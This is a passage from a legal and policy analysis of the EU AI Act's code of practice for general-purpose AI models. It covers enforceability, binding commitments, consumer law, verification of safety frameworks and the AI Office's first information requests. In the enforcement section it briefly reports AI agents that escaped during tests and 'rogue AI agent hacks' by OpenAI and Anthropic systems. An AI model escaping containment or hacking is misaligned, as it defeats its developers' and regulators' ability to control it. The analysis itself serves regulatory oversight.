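Breaking a commitment is therefore not an infringement in itself, but the provider must then show that it complies by an adequate alternative means. In a case about a fine, the Commission must normally prove the infringement. If the provider cannot show an adequate alternative, the Commission could argue that it has breached Article 55(2) as well as the underlying duty. The provider would reply that this in effect punishes it for breaking a voluntary promise.

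A company that keeps every promise is not fully protected either. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the Commission must treat it as compliant on the points the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. The code gives no such presumption. The Commission could still find a breach if, for example, a signatory carried out all the agreed tests but ignored a danger its engineers had noticed. If the company had not known of the danger, it would have a good defence to a fine, because fines require intent or negligence and the Commission itself assessed the code as adequate.

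Providers can rely on the code only until a standard replaces it. The Omnibus now requires the Commission to request standards without undue delay, but this requirement concerns high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose AI models.

### What the Omnibus took away and what it left

The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code and so give it "general validity within the Union". According to recital 41, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The removal is the best textual evidence for reading the code as voluntary, because it eliminated the one procedure that might have extended the code to companies that had not signed it.

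However, under Article 56(9), if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may adopt common rules for meeting the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and those rules would apply to every provider. The companies therefore have a reason to keep the code credible even if nobody can fine them for breaking it.

Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act shows that Articles 53(4), 55(2) and 89(1) still refer to an "approved" code, although the Act no longer contains a procedure for approving one. A signatory under investigation could argue that no approved code exists, so the AI Office has no adherence to monitor. This argument would probably fail, and it would hurt signatories if it succeeded, because they would all have to demonstrate alternative means of compliance. Recital 41 refers instead to codes "assessed as adequate". (It also cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives,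 which is evidently a mistake for Article 55(2).) The new Article 56(6) separately requires the Commission and the AI Board to monitor whether participants achieve the code's objectives.

### The code as a yardstick

In practice, the code matters most as the Commission's checklist, because enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow it. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) expects providers that have not signed to explain why their own measures are sufficient, for instance through a "gap analysis" comparing them with the code's. These providers may also receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

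So a company that refused to sign may still have to explain its compliance in the code's terms. Christoph thinks a visible difference in treatment between signatories and other companies would give more companies a reason to sign. It would also make the code harder to describe as optional. But the Act expressly allows alternatives, so the Commission cannot reject a method merely because it differs from the code's.

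When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101(1) requires it to take account of commitments "made in relevant codes of practice". The article doesn't specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. The guidelines mention only a reduction, and only for commitments that the company has implemented. The guidelines give no percentage, and the Commission keeps its discretion in each case.

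If the Commission increased a fine because a provider had broken a promise in the code, the provider would object that this turns the promise into an obligation. The Commission would have a stronger case for the increase if it used the promise as evidence of negligence, because a company that agreed in writing to carry out a test can hardly claim that it had never thought of it. Against a company that had not signed the code, the Commission would need other evidence, such as internal emails or its competitors' normal practice.

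The Commission promised that during the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not implemented every commitment immediately. Its questions and answers say it would not reproach them for violating the Act, but the separate FAQ on signing says only that the AI Office will "not necessarily" consider that they have broken their commitments. Neither statement helps the provider of a model released today, because the Commission said it would enforce all the duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

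### Can anyone challenge the adequacy assessment?

CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission's opinion of 1 August 2025 confirmed that the code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. An authors' association might want a court to review that opinion because it thinks the copyright chapter is too weak to satisfy Article 53, and a company that has not signed the code might want a review because it thinks the safety chapter goes too far. The AI Board made its own assessment of the code. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission alone makes and publishes the assessment, after taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

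A court would probably reject an action to annul the Commission's 2025 opinion on the code's adequacy, on the ground that the opinion has no binding legal effects. In *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P, 2018), the Court of Justice refused on that ground to hear a challenge to a Commission recommendation on online gambling. A claimant could argue that the adequacy assessment has such effects because recital 41 says providers may rely on codes that have passed it. But providers can still prove their compliance in other ways, and the Commission can still disagree with a provider that relied on the code. In any case, the deadline for challenging the opinion passed in October 2025.

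A challenge to the adequacy assessment is more promising in a national court. In 2021 the Court of Justice examined the validity of European Banking Authority guidelines at the request of a French court, where a French banking federation had contested them (C-911/19). The federation could not have asked the EU courts to annul the guidelines, because they were not binding. An authors' association that sued a signatory could similarly ask the national judge to refer a question about the adequacy assessment to the Court of Justice. The judge would do so only if the answer mattered to the case, for example because the company's whole defence was that it had followed the code.

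A judge may also have to interpret a measure in the code. In *James Elliott* (C-613/14, 2016), a dispute over faulty building material in Ireland, the Court held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard formed part of EU law. The Court relied partly on the presumption of conformity that the standard gave. The code gives no such presumption, so the Court might leave its interpretation to national judges, who could disagree.

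A decision that the code was inadequate would be easier to challenge, because it would take away the signatories' simplest way of showing compliance and allow the Commission to impose common rules. The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years, and each new assessment would set a new deadline for a challenge.

### How the Commission can make a promise binding

Article 93(3) provides the only procedure in the Act for turning a model provider's voluntary promise into a legal obligation. It has several conditions:

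- the provider's model has systemic risk;
- the AI Office has opened a structured dialogue before requesting measures;
- during that dialogue, the provider offers measures to mitigate a systemic risk at EU level;
- the Commission accepts the offer by a decision.

The decision can also declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Christoph compares this with competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

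A promise to respect opt-outs or write better documentation cannot become binding in this way. The Act does not explain the restriction, but the reason is probably that the Commission can already request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 directly. For systemic risks, by contrast, a provider may have several ways to reduce the danger and know better than the Commission which will work. An assurance given in the informal exchanges that the AI Office prefers as its first step also stays voluntary unless the provider repeats it in a structured dialogue.

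The provider can offer what it has already promised in the code. If a Commission decision made that promise binding, the provider would remain bound even if it left the code. It may also offer more than the Commission could have ordered. In *Alrosa* (C-441/07 P, 2010), a competition case about rough diamonds, the Court of Justice accepted that companies may do this to avoid a formal finding against them.

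The weak point of binding commitments under the AI Act is that Article 101 does not expressly allow a fine for breaking one, whereas the competition rules and the DSA do. In 2013 the Commission used its competition powers to fine Microsoft €561 million for breaking a 2009 commitment to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers. Microsoft had failed to show the choice screen to some 15 million of them.

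The Commission might argue that such a breach is a failure to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93". The provider would answer that the Commission accepted an offer rather than requesting a measure. Alternatively, the Commission could rely on the provider's general duty to cooperate under Article 53(3). The Future of Life Institute thinks that this duty covers compliance with requested measures and that the Commission can probably fine a provider for breaching it. The Commission would have to extend the duty further to cover measures that a provider offered.

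The Commission's safest course is to reopen the case, as its procedural regulation allows, and pursue the original breach of Article 55. It could also formally request mitigation, but if it had accepted the commitment before evaluating the model, it would have to do the evaluation first. Officials therefore have reason to avoid closing a case too early in return for a promise.

Closure would not necessarily protect the provider from other claimants. In *Gasorba* (C-547/16, 2017), the Court held that a commitment decision about Repsol's contracts with Spanish petrol stations did not stop national courts from examining whether those contracts were lawful. The same reasoning should apply here if civil courts can hear claims about model providers' duties at all.

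### Advertising that refers to the code

Outside the AI Act, EU consumer law contains a rule written for broken codes. Under Article 6(2)(b) of Directive 2005/29 on unfair commercial practices, a company misleads consumers if it fails to keep a commitment in a code by which it has undertaken to be bound. The rule applies only if:

- the commitment is firm, not aspirational, and someone can verify whether the company kept it;
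- the company indicates in a commercial practice that it is bound by the code;
- the practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision, such as buying a subscription, that he or she would not otherwise have taken.

The provider would first argue that it never undertook to be bound. It could quote the Commission's statement that the code imposes no obligations, and point out that signatories can leave at any time. The claimant could cite the signature form in reply. The claimant has the better argument, because the directive covers voluntary codes by definition and would achieve little if a company could avoid it by calling its code voluntary.

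A commitment to test a model before release is firm enough, and an investigator can verify it, but a commitment to promote a healthy risk culture probably isn't firm enough. The company must also refer to the code in its own dealings with consumers, so the Commission's public list of signatories does not count. A statement on the page where people subscribe to a chatbot would count, but an executive's speech to investors probably would not.

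If the special rule does not apply, the directive's general ban on misleading claims may. A company that tells consumers it tests every model before release misleads them if it skips those tests, whether or not it has signed the code. The directive also prohibits a company from falsely claiming to be a signatory, or falsely claiming that a public body has approved it or its product, without any need to show an effect on consumers. A signatory that advertised its model as "EU-approved" would break the second of these rules, because the Commission has assessed the code, not the model.

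National consumer authorities can enforce these rules, and in many countries consumer associations can too. Harmed consumers must have access to remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or ending their contract. When authorities in several countries act together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries. The exclusivity clause in Article 88 hardly prevents such cases, because the court decides whether the advertising was true, not whether the provider met its duties under Chapter V.

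But an injunction would only order the company to stop making the claim, and the company could obey by deleting a sentence from its website.

Directive 2005/29 protects only consumers, while many companies sell their models mainly to other businesses. Directive 2006/114 prohibits advertising that deceives business customers and is likely to affect their economic behaviour or injure a competitor. Unlike Directive 2005/29, it has no specific rule on companies that break a code they have agreed to follow, and it leaves much of the enforcement to national law. Section 5 of Germany's Unfair Competition Act does cover misleading statements about a company's compliance with such a code, and it protects businesses as well as consumers. A rival that had paid for the tests required by the code could therefore sue a signatory that skipped them but advertised its compliance.

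### Contracts that include the code

A business customer can avoid most of these arguments by writing the code's commitments into its contract with the supplier. The supplier is then contractually bound to the customer to keep them, regardless of how the Commission describes the code.

A customer that wants its supplier to be bound by the code needs a contractual promise to follow named chapters. A warranty that the supplier "is a signatory" is true even if the supplier ignores every commitment, and a promise to comply with applicable law does not clearly cover the code, because the code is not law. The chapters need to be named because a supplier may not have signed them all. xAI, for instance, has not signed the copyright chapter, so its customers could not assume that the company follows it. The contract should also specify which version of the code applies and whether the promise survives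 if the supplier leaves the code.

Large customers, such as banks and governments, may be able to negotiate such a clause, but a start-up that accepts a supplier's standard terms online usually cannot. Even a customer that has one can enforce only its own contract. It may be able to terminate that contract or claim damages, but it cannot make the supplier withdraw the model from everyone else.

### The disinformation code under the Digital Services Act

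The EU has had a similar debate about online platforms. Companies including Google, Facebook and Twitter agreed to a voluntary code on disinformation in 2018, and a stronger version followed in 2022. In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national digital regulators endorsed converting the 2022 code into a code of conduct under Article 45 of the Digital Services Act from 1 July 2025.

| | Code for AI models | Disinformation code |
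|---|---|---|
| Does following it create a presumption of compliance? | No | No |
| Must an independent auditor check the commitments? | Not under the Act | Yes, every year for the largest platforms (Art. 37) |
| What happens after repeated failures? | No specific procedure | Commission and board may invite signatories to act (Art. 45) |
| What if a company refuses to join? | It must show alternative adequate means | An unexplained refusal may count against it (Recital 104) |
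| Is breaking a commitment made binding by decision a ground for a fine? | Not expressly | Yes, up to 6% of turnover (Art. 74) |

The disinformation code remained voluntary after its conversion, but breaking a commitment now has more consequences. An auditor who finds that a large platform has not kept a commitment must report this, and the platform must either take measures or explain why it will not. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure, so the AI Office has to find out about broken commitments by other means.

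Companies also reacted before the change took effect. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not take on the code's fact-checking commitments. Any attempt to give a voluntary code more legal force risks leading companies to promise less. AI model providers could do the same when the Commission next asks them to sign an updated version of their own code.

### One missing evaluation

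Suppose a signatory with a turnover of €20 billion releases a model with systemic risk on 1 February 2027. Its own engineers have tested the model for dangerous hacking skills, but the code's safety chapter normally also requires testing by independent external evaluators. The chapter makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that searched early and found nobody qualified. This company did not search. Its website tells subscribers that it "follows the EU code of practice on AI safety".

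The AI Office would probably raise the matter informally first. The company would argue that Article 55 requires an evaluation but does not say that outsiders must carry it out. If its internal tests were thorough, it has broken the code but probably not the Act. If the tests were superficial, it has breached Article 55(1)(a) and risks a fine of up to €600 million.

The company could also point out that few qualified evaluators exist. The European Commission promised in its guidelines to take into account that this field is still developing. But the argument is much stronger if the company looked for an evaluator and couldn't find one than if it never looked.

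In a structured dialogue, the company might offer to hire external evaluators within 60 days. That offer alone probably would not qualify under Article 93(3), which covers mitigation measures, because an evaluation measures a risk without reducing it. The company should add a measure that reduces the risk, such as blocking the model's most dangerous hacking functions until the results arrive. If the Commission accepted both commitments and the company missed the deadline, the Commission could reopen the case.

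A consumer association could sue over the website at the same time. The commitment is specific, so the company would have to name its evaluators or admit that it had none. It would be harder for the association to show that the statement mattered to subscribers. It might succeed if the company had made safety a main selling point, but its case would be weaker if the statement appeared at the bottom of a page about something else. Even if the association won, the company would have to change only the website, not the model.

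Suppose a German bank uses the model under a contract in which the supplier promises to follow the safety chapter. The bank could demand the missing evaluation, because the contract entitles it to a model that has had one. If the supplier refused, the bank could probably terminate the contract and claim the cost of switching, subject to any cap on damages. It would not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that the supplier had broken the AI Act. The bank has the simplest case of all the outsiders, but only because it negotiated the right clause.

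### What happens when a company leaves the code

The company could instead withdraw its signature on 25 January, a week before the release. The European Commission's FAQ mentions no notice period or penalty for withdrawing. Releasing the model without external evaluators would then break no promise to the Commission, but all the company's duties under the Act would continue. It would have to report how it meets them and explain why its methods are adequate. It could also expect more questions, probably including some about its abrupt withdrawal.

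If a company leaves the code, the Commission can still fine it for earlier breaches of the Act, and any commitment the Commission has made binding by decision remains in force. The bank's contract also continues on its own terms. The company must remove from its advertising any claim that it is a signatory, since consumer law prohibits such claims once they are false. It could still ask for a lower fine based on commitments it kept before leaving, because neither Article 101 nor the guidelines require it to remain a signatory.

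Twitter, now X, drew political criticism when it left the disinformation code in May 2023. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible, replied that the company could run but could not hide. That December the Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the DSA, partly over how it dealt with manipulated information. In 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over misleading blue checkmarks, X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, but not for leaving the code.

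## How anyone can check whether signatories keep to the code

A company's departure from the code is public, but outsiders may see no sign that a signatory is ignoring a commitment. In the example of the missing evaluation, the bank and the consumer association could act only once they knew that no external evaluator had tested the model, and the code gives them few ways of finding out. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments, and a signatory records most of what it does under them in two documents that it sends to the AI Office.

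### The safety framework and the model report

The Safety and Security Framework describes how a company manages systemic risk in general. The Safety and Security Model Report explains why the company considers a particular model safe enough to release.

| | Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Main contents | Criteria for acceptable risk, safeguards planned for each level of risk, forecasts of when the company's models will reach the next level, who is responsible | Justification for the release, evaluation methods and results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, safeguards and their limits, any available reports by external evaluators |
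| When the AI Office receives it | Within five business days of internal approval | By the release date, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| May the company redact that copy? | No | Only where national security law requires it |
| Regular review | At least every 12 months | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with exceptions |
| What the public receives | A summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks | The same, including high-level results and safeguards |

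Suppose a company plans to release its first model with systemic risk on Monday 1 February 2027. It must approve its Framework by 18 January and get it to the AI Office by 25 January. The Model Report is due on the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one by 22 February. The interim report must justify the release but does not have to contain the evaluation results, so people could use the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees those results.

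The duty to publish is weak. A company could argue that a public summary is not "necessary" because the AI Office already has the full document. If it does publish one, it can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, a civil society analysis, welcomes publication as a precedent for public accountability but notes that companies may redact the text. Europeans may learn more from California, where a law called SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

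At least once a year, a signatory must also assess whether it has followed its own Framework and record any instances where it hasn't, with the reasons. This record would be the most useful document for anyone checking compliance. The chapter does not require signatories to send it to anyone, so the AI Office has to ask to see it.

### Who can check which commitment

The table sorts the chapter's main commitments by the outsiders best placed to check them.

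| Who can check | Commitment | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Publishing summaries of the two documents (10) | Whether a summary exists, but not what the company left out |
| The public | Publishing criteria for choosing external evaluators after release (3) | Whether the criteria are on the company's website |
| Downstream providers | Safeguards that withstand attack (5) | How the model behaves when they try to misuse it in their own product |
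| Downstream providers | Telling customers about available channels for reporting serious incidents (9) | Whether the supplier has told them |
| Independent evaluators | Rigorous model evaluations (3) | Whether they had enough access, information and time |
| Independent evaluators | Cybersecurity (6) | Weaknesses they find, if the company hires them to look |
| Only the AI Office | The full Framework (1), identifying risks (2), the decision to release (4), Model Reports (7), responsibilities inside the company (8) | The company's documents and its answers to questions |
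| Only the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Reporting serious incidents (9) | The reports and their dates |

Downstream providers get little information through the safety chapter. Their information comes from the Transparency chapter, in which signatories promise documentation to companies that intend to build on their models (European Commission, 2025). A customer can easily tell whether it has received this documentation, but can't tell from it whether the supplier tested the model for biological risks.

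Some commitments are precise enough to test. Under Measure 1.4, a signatory must give the AI Office its Framework and any update "within five business days of either being confirmed". Anyone who knows the dates of confirmation and delivery could easily check whether the signatory met that deadline.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may release a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable", and the company itself judges this using criteria it wrote. But for the most serious risks, the chapter requires the company to define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to leave a safety margin. An inspector can therefore check whether the company followed its own criteria, but will find it much harder to prove that the criteria were too lax.

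Most of the code's precise commitments are deadlines for sending something to the AI Office, which makes them hard for outsiders to check. If a newspaper reports that a model was involved in a serious cyberattack, readers can work out that the provider had to report the incident within five days of learning of the model's involvement, but they can't see whether it did.

### What independent evaluators can see

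External evaluators are better able to check compliance because they work with the model itself. Signatories must normally use them before release, and afterwards must give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. If evaluators who test the model after release follow certain rules, a signatory may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. Signatories normally cannot delay that publication by more than 30 business days.

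An outside tester still sees only its own part of the process. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes one developer that lets outside testers choose their own methods and does not log their inputs and outputs. The company's experts then rate how serious the findings are and write the reports. Such a tester can tell whether it had enough time and access, but not whether the company gave its findings proper weight.

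Researchers without special access can run public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) analysed 194,955 such questions and found none that tested certain critical autonomous capabilities. It concluded that public benchmarks alone cannot supply the evidence the code calls for. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, describes safety benchmarks for the code's main risks as still in development. A good benchmark score is therefore only weak evidence that a company has kept its commitments, and a bad score is at most a reason to ask questions.

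### How the AI Office checks

The AI Office checks compliance mainly through technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission also describes as a way to improve how providers assess and mitigate systemic risks. The office can ask a signatory for additional random samples from an evaluation, detailed descriptions of its safeguards, or the reasoning behind key decisions. Only the office can compare several companies' unredacted reports. If one company tested for a risk that its rivals overlooked, the office can ask the rivals why.

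This is probably a good way to find honest mistakes, but it is less good at finding deliberate deception, because the office mostly relies on what the company chooses to write down, unless it evaluates the model itself or a whistleblower comes forward. The dialogues are also used both to help companies and to assess them, and these purposes can conflict. Officials who have spent months helping a company improve its risk assessment may be reluctant to declare it inadequate. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, found supervision before August 2026 "very cooperative".

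Signatories set up the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission describes the taskforce's purpose as coherent application of the code. Companies and officials can use it to agree on what a vague measure means, which makes later checking easier, but it does not decide whether a particular company has complied.

In March 2026 the Taskforce discussed risk forecasts and harmful manipulation, both of which the chapter leaves fairly open. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached so far, but the estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must consider, and it is probably harder to measure than a model's ability to find software flaws.

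The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered "marginal-risk" clauses, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Under such a clause, a company may consider advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This is a concession, because Measure 4.2 contains no exception for what competitors do. The office also reviewed what signatories must publish about their web crawlers. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that rightsholders should be able to receive automatic notifications when this information changes, so this is one commitment they can check themselves.

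Outsiders can also use the European Commission's published guidance. The Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 contains a detailed checklist for how a company should divide responsibility for risk, based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries. A journalist could compare a company's published framework with the checklist, though a missing item might be in the unpublished version.

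The AI Office gives some account of its work to the Act's Advisory Forum, whose co-chairs represent commercial and non-commercial views. On 16 November 2026, the Office updated the forum on its enforcement activities, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Studies of the training summaries

Researchers outside the European Commission have started to run their own checks. The easiest thing to check is the summary of training content, which the Act requires from signatories and non-signatories alike. Anyone can look for it, because the Commission expects providers to publish it no later than the model's release, on their official website and wherever else they distribute the model to the public.

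*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries as of January 2026, plus a similar document from Microsoft. It found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It scored each of the five documents out of 242 points, giving full, half or no credit for each question and more weight to important questions.

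| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Phi-4's low score is weak evidence against Microsoft, which did not label the document as the official summary. Because Microsoft released the model in December 2024, it has until August 2027 to publish one. Bria's high score also needs careful interpretation, because the company reports using only licensed data, for which the template requires very little detail. A summary can therefore score well while giving rightsholders almost no information.

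The method has other weaknesses. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and the second assessor checked the first one's scores instead of scoring separately. They also could not compare a summary with the training data, so an invented summary might earn a good grade if it was clear and complete.

In March 2026, only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). When enforcement began in August, the lab had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Its running count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The prospect of fines probably contributed to the increase in summaries, although companies also released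 new models during these months.

A missing summary isn't always a breach. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna in August but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. If Luna is the base model for Sol, the researchers think a single summary may be enough for both, unless the two models differ significantly. They describe their count of missing summaries as preliminary.

Even a complete set of summaries would leave much unknown. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that dataset transparency rules won't produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasoning behind AI systems stay hidden. This is a fair criticism for the code, because a summary can show that a company used a dataset but not whether anyone checked it for dangerous material.

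### Studies of the safety frameworks

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them that year. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 such frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

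These percentages do not measure compliance with the code, because a framework could satisfy the code and still score badly against the standards of a nuclear plant. The researchers assessed what companies had put in writing, not what they did. Their sample also included companies that have not signed the code, such as G42. The researchers work for SaferAI, which campaigns for strong enforcement, but they published their reasoning for all 780 individual scores, so readers can check it.

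Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps, such as pausing development, and a promise worded that way is almost impossible to break. Some commitments also appeared to weaken over time without a clear explanation. The code now requires signatories to explain each change to their Framework in a changelog. This could fix the problem for the AI Office, but the public might not see the explanation, because a published summary could leave it out.

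The study comes close to testing the code on one point. A signatory meets one of the conditions for presumed compliance with Measure 8.1 if it gives the job of monitoring risk to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. Stelling and colleagues looked for a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score was zero. Only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Companies can comply in other ways, and some may have appointed such a person since, but whether they have one is an obvious question for the AI Office to ask.

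An Oxford report, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the published policies of more than a dozen companies directly with the code. It used the code's third draft and gave no scores, so it shows which measures already had precedents in the industry but not which companies comply with the final text.

The voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 suggest why checking matters. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on their public conduct, from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The scores rely on public information, so a company that kept a promise in private could get a low score. The study's main criticism was that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the commitments. The AI Office monitors the EU code, but the public cannot verify its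 results.

### Asking the Commission for the documents

An outsider can ask the Commission for a Model Report. Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and organisations based in the EU, a right of access to documents that the Commission holds, including those it has received from companies. Applicants don't have to give a reason. The Commission must answer within 15 working days, which it can extend by another 15. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider and then go to the General Court or the European Ombudsman.

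The main obstacle is Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission to keep information it obtains under the Act confidential, in particular to protect trade secrets, investigations and public security. The safety chapter confirms that Article 78 covers what signatories send to the AI Office. But the article does not abolish the right of access to documents under Regulation 1049/2001, which contains similar exceptions. An overriding public interest can still justify disclosure under the exceptions for trade secrets and investigations, but not under the one for public security, so the Commission could safely withhold the details of a test for biological weapons.

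Court of Justice judgments support both withholding and releasing documents that EU bodies hold about companies. In *EnBW* (C-365/12 P, 2014), a German energy company wanted the Commission's file on a cartel to claim damages. The Court allowed the Commission to presume, without examining each document, that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the companies involved and the purpose of its investigations. In *PTC Therapeutics* (C-175/18 P, 2020), the Court allowed the European Medicines Agency to release a redacted clinical trial report. The drug company had argued that the whole report was confidential, but had not shown specifically how disclosure would harm it.

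A Model Report resembles the clinical report because a company submits it routinely and it concerns the safety of a product. Once the Commission investigates the model, the cartel case becomes the closer comparison, so an applicant would do better to request the report before an investigation begins. Even then, a heavily redacted report might contain little more than the published summary.

A narrower request is more likely to succeed. The code's most precise commitments are deadlines, so an applicant could ask only for the messages with which each signatory delivered its Framework and Model Reports, with everything except the names and dates removed. The dates are unlikely to be trade secrets. The applicant should ask for existing messages rather than a list, because the regulation does not oblige the Commission to create new documents. If a company released a model in February and delivered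 its Model Report in April, the dates alone would show that it had probably broken the code.

### Should outside auditors check the companies?

Supporters of mandatory audits want an independent professional to see what the public cannot. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous third-party assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices. The contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, organisations that know the work well but might also gain from a rule requiring more of it.

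Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, external evaluators test the model, but no independent party has to check whether the company followed its own Framework. The chapter calls for outside assurance of risk management only "as appropriate", and for outside security reviews only if the company lacks the expertise itself. By contrast, the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year.

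In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a US pledge that focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) emphasised self-policing in its headline. Meta signed this pledge after refusing to sign the EU code, which suggests that it objects more to the European rules than to outside scrutiny.

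Industry's objections to giving the Commission's evaluators deep access, such as the risk of leaked weights and the shortage of qualified people, would also apply to mandatory auditors. If every provider had to hire an auditor at once, some would probably get an inexperienced one, and a superficial audit could make a careless company look safe.

These are good reasons to limit what auditors see, but weaker reasons to leave audits voluntary. Checking whether a company followed its own Framework mostly requires documents and interviews, not access to the model's weights. The company already has to assess this every year. An auditor could review that assessment, send the result to the AI Office, and publish a short statement on whether the company had kept its commitments. The drafters could add this at the code's next review without changing the Act, although a company that disliked it could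 decline to sign the new version.

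## What the first enforcement actions show

As long as outside audits remain voluntary, most checking depends on the AI Office's questions. The office sent its first formal questions in late August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped during tests. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. By then the Commission had not announced any model evaluation, request for corrective measures or fine.

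### The August requests

Sources date the first requests differently because they describe different events. Mätzler gives 24 August, when the AI Office sent them. On 26 August Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview with Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The same day, a Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission's statement of 1 September only repeated this (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*). The date that matters legally is 24 August, because a company's deadline depends on when it received its own request.

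The requests covered copyright and safety. Borak gives a figure of more than 30 for all the requests, while Euractiv links that figure to the copyright questions and reports that only some developers of the most advanced models received safety questions. Euractiv's report fits better with Mätzler's account, in which providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

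| | Safety and security | Copyright and transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Some providers of the most advanced models | More than 30 companies |
| How the Commission chose them | It left out some providers with which it was already in close dialogue | They had published no training summary or had not answered informal questions |
| Main subjects | Protection against theft, outside evaluation, monitoring after release | Compliance with copyright rules, summary of training content |
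| Duties concerned | Article 55 | Article 53(1)(c) and (d) |

The copyright strand was an ordinary follow-up to questions companies had ignored. It is harder to explain how the Commission chose companies for the safety strand, because it has not published a list of recipients. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients. But Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, wrote in mid-September that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request.

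Both companies were already in talks with the Commission by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If the Commission left them out in August for that reason, the companies with the best-known incidents could answer informally for about six more weeks. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer only if the answer was to a formal request. The talks may have got the Commission information sooner, but they also gave the companies less reason to be careful.

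The Commission made the requests under Article 91. Euractiv reports that companies had to answer them, despite the title "Simple request for information", but that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not replying. Article 91 does not require a second request, so a provider that waits for one is relying on the Commission's discretion.

### What the Commission wanted to know

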